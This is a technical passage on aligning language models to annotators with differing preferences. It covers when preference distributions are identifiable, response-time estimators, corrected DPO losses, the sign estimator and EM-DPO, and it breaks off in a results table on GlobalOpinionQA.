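A person's θ must be independent of the features of the options they see. This extends the earlier assumption about prompts to responses, so a chatbot that uses earlier conversations to adapt its responses to the person would violate it.

Finally, each choice must include at least three options. Standard pairwise datasets don't meet this condition, but a developer can satisfy it more easily than the others.

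The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in features the analyst already knows, and that each person's choices among three responses follow the exponential formula above. A list of measurable characteristics may be a fair approximation for cars or breakfast cereal, but nobody has such a list for text. A network's internal activations can serve as features, but there are thousands of them, and the analysis will miss a type of annotator who cares about irony if the features do not register irony. Chidambaram and colleagues say that their training algorithm can use any reward model, but they leave identification for nonlinear rewards as an open question.

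### Identifiable but hard to estimate

Identification assumes unlimited data, so the distribution of types can be identifiable but still very hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, in the setting of Fox and colleagues, the cumulative distribution function and quantiles are only "irregularly" identifiable. Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, expresses the problem as an infinite efficiency bound, which means that no well-behaved estimator achieves the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error. The affected quantities include the share of annotators who place negative weight on length, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether that group is large enough to deserve its own policy.

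When people choose among the three responses with features −1, 0 and +1, two opposed camps at θ = ±0.5 pick the middle response 30.7% of the time. A population whose preferences follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance picks it 31.0% of the time. Telling the two populations apart takes roughly 140,000 labels. If preferences are eight times as strong, the figures are 1.8% and about 11%, and a hundred labels are plenty. Small differences between responses, which the theorem uses, therefore provide little information about whether people fall into types. Large differences provide more, but conclusions drawn from them depend more heavily on the choice model being right at the extremes.

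These results apply when the distribution of preferences may take any smooth shape. Assuming in advance that there are, say, three types reduces the problem to estimating three preference vectors and the share of annotators who hold each one, which can be much easier. But the analysis will then produce three types even if preferences form a continuum.

### Are three options necessary?

Chidambaram and colleagues describe three-way choices as necessary. They write that binary labels cannot recover the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each user gives a finite number of labels. Their proof covers only the case of one label per user. The claim is correct in that case if any preference vector is possible.

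Single binary labels identify the whole distribution of preferences, under the theorem's other conditions, if the developer can rule out annotators with exactly opposite preferences, θ and −θ. Suppose everybody prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, at least slightly, while disagreeing about everything else. If one annotator holds θ, nobody holds −θ, because that person would prefer inaccuracy, so no two annotators' preferences cancel out. This assumption is plausible for ordinary questions with a factual answer. It is much less plausible for refusals or political topics, where some annotators want what others object to.

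Nor does the claim hold if each person labels two pairs and the dataset links the two labels. The probability that one person picks the first response in both pairs is

E[σ(X · θ) · σ(X′ · θ)],

where X and X′ are the feature differences of the two pairs. Multiplying the expansions of the two factors produces a term in (X · θ)(X′ · θ), which does not change when θ becomes −θ. Further terms supply the remaining even moments, and single labels already supply the odd ones. Two linked comparisons per person, on sufficiently varied pairs, therefore identify the distribution under the same conditions on tails, feature variation and independence. In the population with θ = ±4, one person asked twice about a pair one feature unit apart gives the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person.

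The two pairs can be different, so the developer need not worry that people will remember their first answer. A choice among three responses provides similar information, since picking a over b and c gives two linked comparisons from one person, and the annotator reads three responses instead of four. But many datasets could supply linked binary labels without extra annotation by keeping an annotator identifier.

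Learning the vector of a particular person takes much more. Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary labels can do this as well. Rearranging the choice model for one person gives

X · θ = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that this person prefers the first response. Each pair provides one linear equation. If θ has d entries, d pairs whose feature differences all point in different directions (none a combination of the others) determine it. With three features, three pairs are enough in principle.

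In practice the number of comparisons needed is larger, because a label records which response a person picked and not the probability p. An analyst has to fit θ to many labels or ask about each pair repeatedly. The number of features matters even more. Aouad and colleagues used preference vectors with 2,880 entries for their simulated personas. At one minute per comparison, a human annotator would need 48 hours to judge 2,880 pairs once. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that this approach becomes unrealistic as reward models become richer.

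That conclusion applies to finding each person's exact vector when nothing is known about the population. If people fall into a few distinct types and the developer knows the types' rewards, a handful of labels may be enough to tell which type a person is. In the ±4 example, one comparison between neighbouring responses classifies 98% of people correctly. Learning the types is the hard part, but the developer can combine labels from different people to do it. In the simulated training runs of Chidambaram and colleagues, both kinds of data helped only as far as the algorithm could use them, and an algorithm may not make full use of the data even when they are sufficient for identification.

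### Response times

A developer can also recover the average reward from one binary label per anonymous person, if they record how long each decision took. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this tendency in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to measure strength of preference, which a binary label doesn't include.

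They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions. A person's evidence about two responses fluctuates randomly, with an average upward speed v, called the drift. The drift equals the first response's utility minus the second's, so it is negative if the person prefers the second. The person chooses the first response when the evidence reaches a threshold κ and the second when it reaches −κ. The probability of choosing the first is σ(2κv), so if one ignores response times, the model matches Bradley-Terry with a reward gap of 2κv.

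In the 70/30 population with κ = 1, majority members, who have a gap of 1, take 0.92 time units on average to choose, and minority members, who have a gap of 4, take 0.48. The people who choose a are almost all from the majority and average 0.92. Those who choose b are a mixture of majority and minority members and average 0.65. In the uniform population with a gap of 0.07, those who choose a and those who choose b both average 1.00. Response times therefore distinguish these two populations, which no analysis of the choices alone could do.

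To estimate the average drift, Echenique and colleagues code each choice as z = +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight w(t) that depends on the response time t. They construct the weight so that the average of z · w(t) for a person with drift v is exactly v, whatever v is. They also prove that only one smooth function has this property. For quick decisions it is close to

κ/t − 1/κ.

With κ = 1, a choice made in 0.25 time units has a weight of 3.0. The weight falls to 1.0 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit, and almost zero at 2 units. Averaging z · w(t) over many people gives the average drift, which is the average reward gap up to the constant 2κ. When rewards are linear in known features, an ordinary linear regression of z · w(t) on the feature differences recovers the average preference vector.

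The developer does not know κ, but can estimate it from the fastest responses, because very quick decisions are rarer when the threshold is high. Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over the dataset for a large λ and calculate κ from the result. The estimate becomes accurate only as λ grows, and λ can grow only slowly with the number of labels. Under their rule, going from 5,000 labels to a million only doubles λ. They reduce the resulting error by combining estimates at λ and 4λ, and prove that the complete procedure converges to the true average if drifts are bounded.

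In their simulations, the error of the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit levelled off as the sample grew, while the error of the response-time estimator kept falling. They also tested the estimator on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They fitted a preference vector to each participant separately, averaged the vectors, and tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous subsamples. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average, while the ordinary fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The response-time estimate was therefore off by about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 for the ordinary fit. This is a small improvement on a two-feature problem where the ordinary fit was already nearly right.

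People comparing chatbot responses spend most of their time reading, unlike people choosing between sums of money. If reading adds one time unit to a decision that took 0.25, the weight falls from 3.0 to 0.06, and a strong preference looks like indifference. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent on things other than deciding, but reading time varies with the length of the text, the reader's speed and whether the reader finishes. Annotators could therefore appear to have weaker preferences between long responses just because the responses are long.

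The estimator also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Someone with a high threshold is cautious and chooses slowly and consistently. Response times could in principle distinguish this caution from strength of preference, which choices alone cannot do, but the main theorems do not cover thresholds that vary between people. Standard preference datasets contain no response times, so testing the method on language-model comparisons would require new data. The method estimates only the average preference, which can guide the training of a single policy but not of separate ones.

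## Correcting the loss for a single policy

Anonymous comparisons alone do not determine which response has the higher average reward. A method that trains one policy towards the average therefore needs either more informative labels or an assumption about the population. Shirali and colleagues describe three methods that use labels for which the developer knows the author or type. Aouad and colleagues keep the labels anonymous and assume that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average.

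### Adding a variance term

Let Δ_u be type u's reward gap between responses a and b, Δ̄ the average gap in the population, and V the variance of the gaps across people. DPO goes wrong because it treats σ(Δ̄) as the share of labels for a, while the actual share is the average of σ(Δ_u). A Taylor expansion around Δ̄ gives

σ(Δ_u) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + σ′(Δ̄)(Δ_u − Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)(Δ_u − Δ̄)².

The middle term vanishes in the average over people, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

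P(a ≻ b) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) · V.

The second derivative σ″ is positive for negative gaps and negative for positive ones, so disagreement pulls the share of labels towards one half. In the 70/30 population, with its gaps of +1 and −4, the average gap is −0.5 and the variance is 5.25. At that average gap, DPO's formula predicts that a wins 37.8% of labels. The corrected formula predicts 52.9%, and the true share is 51.7%. The approximation is less accurate for two equally common types with gaps of 4 and −1, where DPO's formula gives 82%, the corrected formula gives 52%, and the true share is 63%.

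Shirali and colleagues build a loss from this, which they call first-order corrected DPO. They put the implicit gap g in place of Δ̄ and maximise the likelihood of the labels under

σ(g) + (c/2) · σ″(g) · V.

The number c sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has c = 0, and the derivation gives c = 1. The expression is not a true probability and can fall below zero, so the method raises any value below a small positive threshold to that threshold before taking the logarithm.

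To estimate V, a developer needs pairs of labels by the same person. Let p be the share of labels for a, and let p₂ be the probability that one person, asked twice, would pick a both times. Then p₂ − p² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Near the average, a small change in someone's gap changes that person's choice probability by σ′(Δ̄) times as much, which gives

V ≈ (p₂ − p²) / σ′(Δ̄)².

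Shirali and colleagues' method does not require any annotator to judge the same pair twice. They train a model to predict the joint probability of one annotator's choices in any two comparisons, then give it the same pair for both comparisons. The model therefore has to extrapolate to a kind of input that may never occur in its training data.

The estimate of V is also an approximation, and a poor one for the 70/30 population. There p₂ is 0.374 and p² is 0.267, so the formula gives a variance of 1.9 instead of 5.25. The estimate is too low because the strong minority's choice probability is already close to zero and barely changes as its gap moves further from the average. With this estimate, the corrected prediction at the true average gap is 43%, compared with 53% using the true variance.

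During training the developer does not know Δ̄ and has to use the current implicit gap in the variance formula too. For a single pair, the corrected probability then simplifies to

½ + (σ(g) − ½) · (1 − cτ / (4σ′(g))),

where τ is the persistent disagreement defined earlier, equal to 4(p₂ − p²) when everyone has a preference. Training starts at the reference policy, where g = 0 and the last factor is 1 − cτ. Since τ is never above 1, a correction of c = 1 cannot make this factor negative, and the implicit gap moves towards the response with more labels, just as it does in ordinary DPO. In the 70/30 population it settles at +0.12. That is further from the true −0.5 than the +0.07 that DPO learns without any correction.

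A stronger correction does reverse the ranking. With τ at 0.43, the factor becomes negative once c exceeds about 2.3, and at c = 3 the learned gap is −0.23. That is the right sign for this population but the wrong sign for others, such as the earlier population with the same p and τ. That population has two equally common types with gaps of 1.69 and −1.45, so its average gap is +0.12, which is what the correction learns at c = 1. The developer cannot tell which population they have from the labels on this pair, even repeated ones.

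With many responses, the correction can help even at c = 1, because it enlarges the fitted gaps more on contentious pairs than on others, which can change how the responses rank. In Shirali and colleagues' forty-response simulation, the corrected policy at c = 1 already favoured responses near −10 and 10, as the average-reward policy does, instead of the compromises near 0. Larger values of c brought it closer to the average-reward policy. The researchers do not recommend a value, and a developer who does not know the true rewards would have no obvious way to choose one.

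### Training only on agreement

A second method requires a label from every type on every pair. Take two equally common types with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the odds that both pick a rather than both pick b are

σ(Δ₁)σ(Δ₂) / (σ(−Δ₁)σ(−Δ₂)) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

When the two types agree, they therefore both choose a with probability σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = σ(2Δ̄). The gaps are added before σ is applied, so the curvature of σ no longer causes a problem. With K equally common types, the probability that they all choose a, given that they all agree, is σ(KΔ̄).

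This suggests a simple loss: discarding every pair on which the types disagree and applying DPO to the rest, with the implicit gap multiplied by K. In existing code, that means multiplying β by K. The method is statistically consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, it yields the average-reward policy at the original β.

Suppose the two types have gaps of +1 and −4. Both pick *a* 1.3% of the time, and both pick *b* 26.4% of the time. The log-odds of these two outcomes are −3, and half of that is −1.5, the correct average of the gaps. Strength of preference affects the result because agreement requires one type to choose against its own preference, which the first type does fairly often and the second almost never. But the method discards the remaining 72% of label sets, on which the types disagree.

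The number of wasted labels grows quickly with the number of types. The method gives each type equal weight, so a 70/30 population needs ten labels per pair, seven from the majority and three from the minority. With gaps of +1 for the majority and −4 for the minority, about one set in 10,000 is unanimous, so each usable comparison requires around 100,000 labels. Even ten indifferent annotators would all agree only once in 512 attempts on average.

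The developer also has to know the types beforehand. Asking two random people about each pair and keeping the cases where they agree does not remove this requirement. Both pick a with probability p² and both pick b with probability (1 − p)², so the log-odds are exactly twice the pooled log-odds, and halving them gives the gap that DPO would have learned anyway. Datasets with several annotators per pair therefore cannot replace a label from each type. Shirali and colleagues mention questionnaires as one way to infer who belongs to which type.

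Discarding disagreements causes another problem when the model cannot express every reward. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO then fits the most frequent pairs at the expense of the others. Filtering removes most of the contentious pairs and leaves nearly all of the easy ones, so a restricted model will be most accurate where the types hardly differ. The consistency guarantee does not cover this case because it requires a model that can express every reward.

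### Why the disagreements are unusable

It would be natural to look for a better loss that also learns from split label sets. Theorem 6.2 of Shirali and colleagues rules this out under certain conditions. There are more than three types, equally common, who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and each labels every pair once. The loss is an average over label sets, and each set's contribution depends on the prompt and the responses only through the trained policy and the reference policy. Any such loss that is consistent must ignore the label sets on which the types disagree. (The agreement loss above isn't the only consistent one. Shirali and colleagues give another, which also uses only unanimous sets.)

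Their proof first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through the implicit gap, then compares the loss's slopes for label sets that differ in one or two votes. A shorter argument can replace the second step, at least for a smooth loss. For any split, say three types for a and one for b, and any number t, there is a population in which the first three types prefer a so strongly, and the fourth prefers b so strongly, that nearly every label set shows this split, while the four gaps still average t. A consistent loss must have its minimum at an implicit gap of t for this population. Since almost all the data consist of this one split, the loss for the split must have zero slope at t. This holds for every t, so the loss for the split is constant and the split has no effect on training.

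The argument fails for unanimous label sets, as it should. If every type strongly prefers a, the average gap must be large, so it can't take an arbitrary value. The argument doesn't require four types, so the result seems to hold for two or three as well.

For example, suppose four types have reward gaps of 1, 1, 1 and −3 between a and b. If each type labels the pair once, 39% of the label sets are three-to-one for a and only 15% are three-to-one for b, while unanimous votes for each are equally rare. A loss that moved the policy towards the majority in three-to-one votes would therefore make it favour a, even though a and b have the same average reward.

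The disagreements contain information about the average because, over many labels, how often each type picks a reveals that type's gap. But a loss that processes one label set at a time, and retains information only in a single policy, cannot track these frequencies separately for each type.

### Relabelling with averaged rewards

Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model on each annotator type's labels, averaging the models' rewards for every response, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. Ordinary DPO on the new labels then aims at the average-reward policy. The method uses every label and avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer has to train and store several extra models. Different types can label different pairs, so data collection is much easier than for the agreement loss.

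In the 70/30 population, the two reward models would learn gaps of +1 and −4, whose weighted average is −0.5. The developer should then label b the winner with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. If the developer instead always labelled b the winner, DPO would learn the right order but not the right gap, because under a Bradley-Terry model a response always wins only if the gap is infinite.

The average is only as accurate as the estimates of the strongest preferences. An annotator whose rewards for two responses differ by 10 picks the less valued one about once in 22,000 labels, so a gap of 10 is hard to distinguish from a gap of 7 in a realistic dataset. The sign of the average gap is sometimes easier to establish. In the earlier example, where 90% of annotators prefer b by 0.5 and the rest find it offensive, a has the higher average reward if the minority's gap exceeds 4.5. About 300 labels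 from that minority, all for a, would be fairly good evidence that it does.

Mistakes limit how strong a preference can appear. If annotators accidentally click the wrong response 1% of the time, even an absolute preference looks like a gap of only about 4.6. In this example, that would barely be enough to get the ranking right. If the minority were somewhat smaller, the ranking would be wrong no matter how offensive they found the response. The agreement loss has the same weakness, because it also estimates strength from how rarely people choose against their preference. Both methods are consistent only if the Bradley-Terry model still holds for near-certain choices, where it is hardest to check.

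Shirali and colleagues cite earlier work in which relabelling followed by DPO was effective, but they did not test the method with different types of annotators. Relabelling seems the most practical of their three proposals if the types are known and the reward model for each type is accurate.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about annotators. Their sign estimator fits a reward function by counting how often it ranks a pair in the same order as the label, and it ignores the size of the predicted gap. In place of the cross-entropy loss it uses

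−E[z · sign(r(a) − r(b))],

where z is +1 if the annotator picked a and −1 if the annotator picked b. If r can take any form, the result is the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. That is Kemeny's rule in social choice theory, whereas the cross-entropy loss leads to the Borda count.

The method recovers the average-reward ranking if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation of +δ in the gap is as common as one of −δ. When the average gap is zero, the deviations then cancel and exactly half the labels favour a. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount raises that share. The response with the higher average reward therefore wins more than half the labels in every direct comparison. (Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, which is not quite enough. Three equally common types could deviate by 1, 0 and −1 on a and by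 0, −1 and 1 on b. Both sets are symmetric, but the deviations in the gap are 1, 1 and −2. Their proof works if the deviations are symmetric for all responses jointly.)

Normally distributed preference vectors satisfy the assumption, and Aouad and colleagues note that economists routinely use such distributions to model differences in taste. Any two equally common types satisfy it too. In the earlier example, with preference vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1) for accuracy and length, the ordinary fit could favour an answer that was one unit less accurate and five units longer. Annotators prefer that answer in 49.7% of direct comparisons, so the sign estimator would correctly rank it second, although with such a small margin a single pair provides little evidence.

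The 70/30 population is not symmetric, since its majority lies 1.5 above the average gap and its minority 3.5 below. Because a wins 51.7% of the labels, the sign estimator wrongly ranks it first, as DPO does. Even small departures from symmetry can make it rank the wrong option first. If 51% of people prefer a by 10 and 49% prefer b by 11, the average favours b slightly, but 51% of the labels favour a. When preferences are this strong, the estimator ranks first whichever option more people prefer. It also repeats DPO's mistake with the three summary lengths, but it corrects the other 51/49 example, where a wins both of its direct comparisons.

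For linear rewards, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length. This is a minor problem in two-stage RLHF, because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing β, which developers tune anyway. It would be a serious problem in DPO. If DPO's implicit reward gap were used in the estimator's loss, β would drop out, since multiplying a gap by a positive number does not change its sign. The loss would then not determine how far the policy should move from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues present the method as a replacement for the loss in reward modelling and do not test it in DPO. A developer could combine the two by using the fitted reward to relabel data, but would have to choose the reward's scale.

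Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and the true direction shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. The estimate still converges much faster than general methods for estimating a whole distribution of preferences, which slow down as the number of features grows. The slow rate makes sense because only pairs with an average gap near zero help locate the boundary between winning and losing, and the labels on those pairs are almost evenly split.

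Besides symmetry, the proof of this rate requires the feature differences between responses to vary continuously, stay within bounds and include small differences in every direction. It also requires some fixed share of people to lie close to the average in every direction of taste. A bell curve meets this last condition, but two sharply separated types may not, and the pair with vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1) does not. The estimator still converges to the right direction for that pair, but the theorem gives no rate. The guarantee is therefore weakest for populations of distinct types, which are the kind the hidden-type model describes.

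The loss is also hard to optimise. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a predicted gap changes sign, so its gradient is zero on the flat parts and gradient descent cannot make progress. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues replace sign(t) with 2σ(λt) − 1, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and increase λ from 1 to 15 during training. A convex loss such as the logistic one, the usual remedy in machine learning, would bring back the distorted fit.

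### Tests with simulated annotators

All the published tests of these methods use simulated annotators. Real annotators do not reveal their average reward, so simulation is the simplest way to know the right answer, but it requires researchers to assume how people choose.

Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement loss in the earlier Llama-3-8B experiment with simulated length preferences, which had 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs. They used the runs on anonymous labels as the baseline. For the agreement loss, they asked the three simulated types again and again until all three agreed, and used the agreed choice as the label. The figures show how often the resulting model ranked a test pair in the same order as the true average reward, averaged over five training runs:

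| | Ordinary loss, anonymous labels | Agreement loss, labels from all types |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

The agreement loss did better in every run, but for DPO the improvement ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points. The average gain of 4.3 points is small compared with the 22-point gap between DPO and the reward model, which the agreement loss left unchanged.

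Repeated questioning also avoided the method's main drawback, which is losing the pairs that annotators disagree on. The agreement loss trained on as many comparisons as the baseline and on just as many contentious ones. A computer supplied the extra labels. Three indifferent annotators would need twelve labels on average to agree on one pair, and strongly opposed ones would need far more. Real people might also give the same answer each time and never agree. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the loss has the right target, but it does not show that the method's benefits justify the extra labels. In the forty-response simulation, where Shirali and colleagues did discard the disagreements, the agreement loss still produced a policy close to the average-reward policy.

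Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on the 200 digital twins described earlier, without making the personas' preferences symmetric. The ordinary fit pointed 63 degrees away from the average preference vector, and the sign estimator pointed 42 degrees away. The share of pairs that the fitted reward ranked in the wrong order fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. In one place they describe this as a 40% reduction, but these figures amount to 29%.

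They also compared the sign estimator with a method that uses annotator identifiers to group people and fits a separate reward to each group. With two groups, this method beat the ordinary fit but not the sign estimator, and it got worse with three or five. Each simulated annotator had labelled only five pairs, which is very little data for assigning someone to a group when each preference vector has 2,880 entries.

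It is less clear that the sign estimator did better because it corrects for differences between people. When Aouad and colleagues multiplied the variance of the personas' preferences by twelve, the ordinary fit's error rose to 74 degrees and the sign estimator's to 50. The sign estimator's advantage grew only from 22 degrees to 25, and it would probably have grown more if most of it came from handling disagreement. Some of it may instead come from how the two losses behave when there are thousands of coefficients to estimate from noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues do not report a run in which all the personas had the same preferences, which would help separate the two explanations because any remaining advantage could not come from disagreement.

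## EM-DPO: learning one policy per hidden type

A developer who can deploy several policies can train one for each type instead of averaging rewards across types. If the types were recorded, the developer could simply run DPO separately on each type's comparisons. For hidden types, Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which estimates who belongs to which type while training the policies. It adapts expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for data from a mixture of unlabelled groups. EM uses the current models to estimate each person's group, refits the models using those estimates, and repeats both steps.

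### One round of the algorithm

EM-DPO starts with comparisons grouped by annotator, a number of types K, and K copies of DPO's starting model. As before, it assumes that there are finitely many types and that prompts do not depend on type.

The first step works out how probable each type is for each annotator. Let q_k be the current estimate of type k's share of the population, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that policy k's implicit reward assigns to the j-th choice of annotator i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that annotator i belongs to type k is

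γ_ik = q_k · Π_j P_k(i, j) / Σ_l q_l · Π_j P_l(i, j).

Suppose there are two types with equal estimated shares, and one annotator has made three choices. Policy 1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. Policy 2 gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.06. The annotator therefore belongs to type 1 with probability 0.336/0.396, or about 0.85. The first choice multiplies the odds of type 1 by about 2.7, while the third multiplies them by only 1.2, because the two policies give it similar probabilities.

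Bayes' rule normally also includes the probability that someone of each type receives those prompts. Under the assumption about prompts, this probability is the same for every type, so it cancels. If the assumption fails, the prompts are evidence of type that the formula leaves out.

The second step updates the shares and the policies. The new q_k is the average of γ_ik over all annotators. Policy k is retrained to minimise

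−Σ_i γ_ik · Σ_j log P_k(i, j),

which is the DPO loss with a weight on each comparison. In the example, all three of the annotator's comparisons count 0.85 in policy 1's loss and 0.15 in policy 2's. The next round then recomputes the type probabilities with the new policies.

The weights come from the likelihood of the whole dataset, whose logarithm is

Σ_i log(Σ_k q_k · Π_j P_k(i, j)).

Differentiating this with respect to the parameters of policy k gives

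Σ_i γ_ik · Σ_j ∇log P_k(i, j),

the same direction in which weighted DPO moves the policy. A standard result about EM also guarantees that a round never lowers the likelihood, provided that retraining improves each policy's weighted loss.

Some earlier methods assign each annotator entirely to the most probable type, which exaggerates the differences between types when the evidence is weak. Suppose two equally common types pick response a 70% and 30% of the time, and each person labels the pair once. A hard assignment puts everyone who picked a into type 1, so policy 1 learns that type 1 always picks a. If each label is instead weighted by the probability that its annotator is type 1, and the policies already have the right values, a makes up 70% of policy 1's weighted labels, matching type 1's true rate.

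Chidambaram and colleagues' October 2025 pseudocode omits β from the choice probabilities, although their derivation includes it. Following the pseudocode literally would produce nearly hard assignments. At β = 0.1, the value in their language-model experiments, the log-odds of each choice would be ten times too large, and the probability that the annotator in the example belongs to type 1 would exceed 0.99999.

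The same algorithm works when annotators choose the best of three or more responses, and they don't have to rank the others. The choice probabilities then follow the exponential formula given earlier for three options, using policy k's implicit rewards.

### Linked labels and the one-label limit

EM-DPO relies on annotator identifiers because someone's type is hard to infer from a single choice. If one type picks a certain kind of response 70% of the time and an equally common type picks it 30% of the time, a guess based on one label is wrong 30% of the time. With five labels from the same person, the error rate falls to 16%, and with 32 it is about 1%. These guesses determine which comparisons train which policy, even if the developer never needs to know an individual's type.

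Estimating types and policies together also pools data from similar annotators. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares joint clustering with methods that first fit a model to each user, then cluster the models. In an experiment with 30 users who each gave 50 pieces of feedback, joint clustering degraded less as the number of clusters grew. Fitting each user separately is unreliable when feedback is scarce, and errors in those fits carry over into the clusters.

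With one binary label per person, EM-DPO has the identification problem described earlier, in which opposite preferences cancel. Suppose half the annotators choose a and half choose b, and EM starts with two equally common types whose policies assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to a. When policy 1 is retrained, labels favouring a get weight 0.7 and labels favouring b get weight 0.3. Since the two groups are equally large, 70% of policy 1's weighted labels favour a, and retraining leaves the policy unchanged. The same happens with starting values of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.5, so EM-DPO returns the degree of conflict it started with, however much data it has.

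Choices among three responses can break this deadlock. In the earlier population, half the people have θ = 4, half have θ = −4, and the responses have feature values −1, 0 and +1. Two policies with θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1 predict that about a third of people will choose the middle response, but only 1.8% do. Each round therefore moves the policies further apart, though slowly at first. With unlimited data and exact retraining in the linear model, five rounds take them from ±0.1 to ±0.7, and ten rounds take them to ±3.9.

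The number of types also affects how many responses annotators must rank when rewards for different prompts are largely unrelated. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 2016 result on rankings of m responses by K types. If each type can have any rewards for those responses, the types are not identifiable when m is at most 2K − 1, so even two types need rankings of at least four responses. The three-option theorem avoids this limit by assuming that rewards are linear in known features, which connects choices across many sets of responses. A language model falls somewhere between these cases because it shares parameters across prompts, but its rewards have no simple form.

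Li and colleagues give an example of two populations that short rankings can't distinguish. In the first, half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C, and the other half B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. No set of three responses contains both pairs, so if each annotator ranks at most three responses, the data look the same for both populations. But if each annotator compared A with B and then C with D, the two binary labels would distinguish the populations, provided they were recorded as coming from the same person.

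### Starting values, the number of types and the cost

If the K policies start out identical, EM-DPO cannot separate them. Because they all give each choice the same probability, EM-DPO assigns every annotator equally to every type and trains every policy on the same weighted data. The policies therefore stay identical, and each learns what ordinary DPO would learn from the pooled data.

To avoid this, Chidambaram and colleagues take their initial assignments from K-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance. They also suggest using demographic information or another language model's judgments. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to the starting values and can converge to saddle points, where the likelihood is flat but not at a maximum. It can also stop at a local maximum where, for example, one policy serves two types and two policies share a third. Statisticians usually repeat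 EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, but here each repetition means training K language models again.

Bad groupings can remove the benefit of having groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) groups users into clusters for a different method, based on reinforcement learning. That method's advantage over ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization shrank as random assignments replaced the K-means clusters, and disappeared when all the assignments were random. EM-DPO can correct some initial mistakes because it updates the assignments, but only if the preference labels contain enough information about annotators' types.

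Chidambaram and colleagues choose the number of policies, K, by training with several values and comparing the results on a validation set of extensive preferences from a small, diverse group of users. In their language-model experiments, accuracy showed no trend as K changed. The margin between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, so they used four policies for both datasets. One dataset has four true types, but the other has three. They also generated validation data from every true type, which a developer who doesn't know the types could not do deliberately.

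Memory grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least that fast, since more types may also need more rounds. For Mistral 7B, Chidambaram and colleagues used eight H100 processors and five rounds of EM, and report that one DPO run took about 15 minutes. If that is the time for one policy in one round, four policies and five rounds take about five hours. Computing the types' probabilities takes additional time, because every policy has to score every response in the dataset in each round.

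Policies can share some parameters, but the developer then has to train them jointly. Li and colleagues share parameters by using LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a single base model, so they don't have to store K complete models.

### A small test with three responses

In their 2024 version, Chidambaram and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 simulated annotators and a small neural network that chose among three responses. They drew the annotators from types with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, each with a different favourite response. Each annotator labelled ten pairs, and the estimated shares converged to the sample's actual shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%.

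This confirms that the algorithm works when the types are easy to recognise. The favourite response's reward was about 15 higher than the others' on average, and the rewards had almost no noise, so ten choices are nearly always enough to identify someone's type. The test used one random seed.

### Opinions in four countries

The first language-model experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national polls on politics, religion, economics and related topics. It simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each annotator answered 32 questions, with the preferred answer drawn from their country's poll results and a second answer chosen at random as the rejected one. The 1,500 training annotators produced 48,000 pairs, and another 400 annotators were used for testing. The results below come from the October 2025 preprint of Chidambaram and colleagues'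 AISTATS paper.

For example, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. When those two answers form a pair, the simulated Mexican annotator prefers "support" with probability 84/97, or 87%. The labels therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly within each country, with the logarithm of an answer's poll share as its reward. Labels from real annotators may not fit the model this well.

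Chidambaram and colleagues compared EM-DPO with three baselines. Plain DPO trains one policy on pooled data. Cluster DPO groups users by K-means, using numerical representations of the texts they preferred, and then trains one policy per group. True-label DPO trains on large amounts of data with the real types recorded. In the table, the reward margin is the average difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Each cell gives margin, then accuracy:

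| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label DPO | 0.733 / 70.3% | 1.302 / 74.0% | 1.233 / 73.8% | 1.183 / 77.9% |
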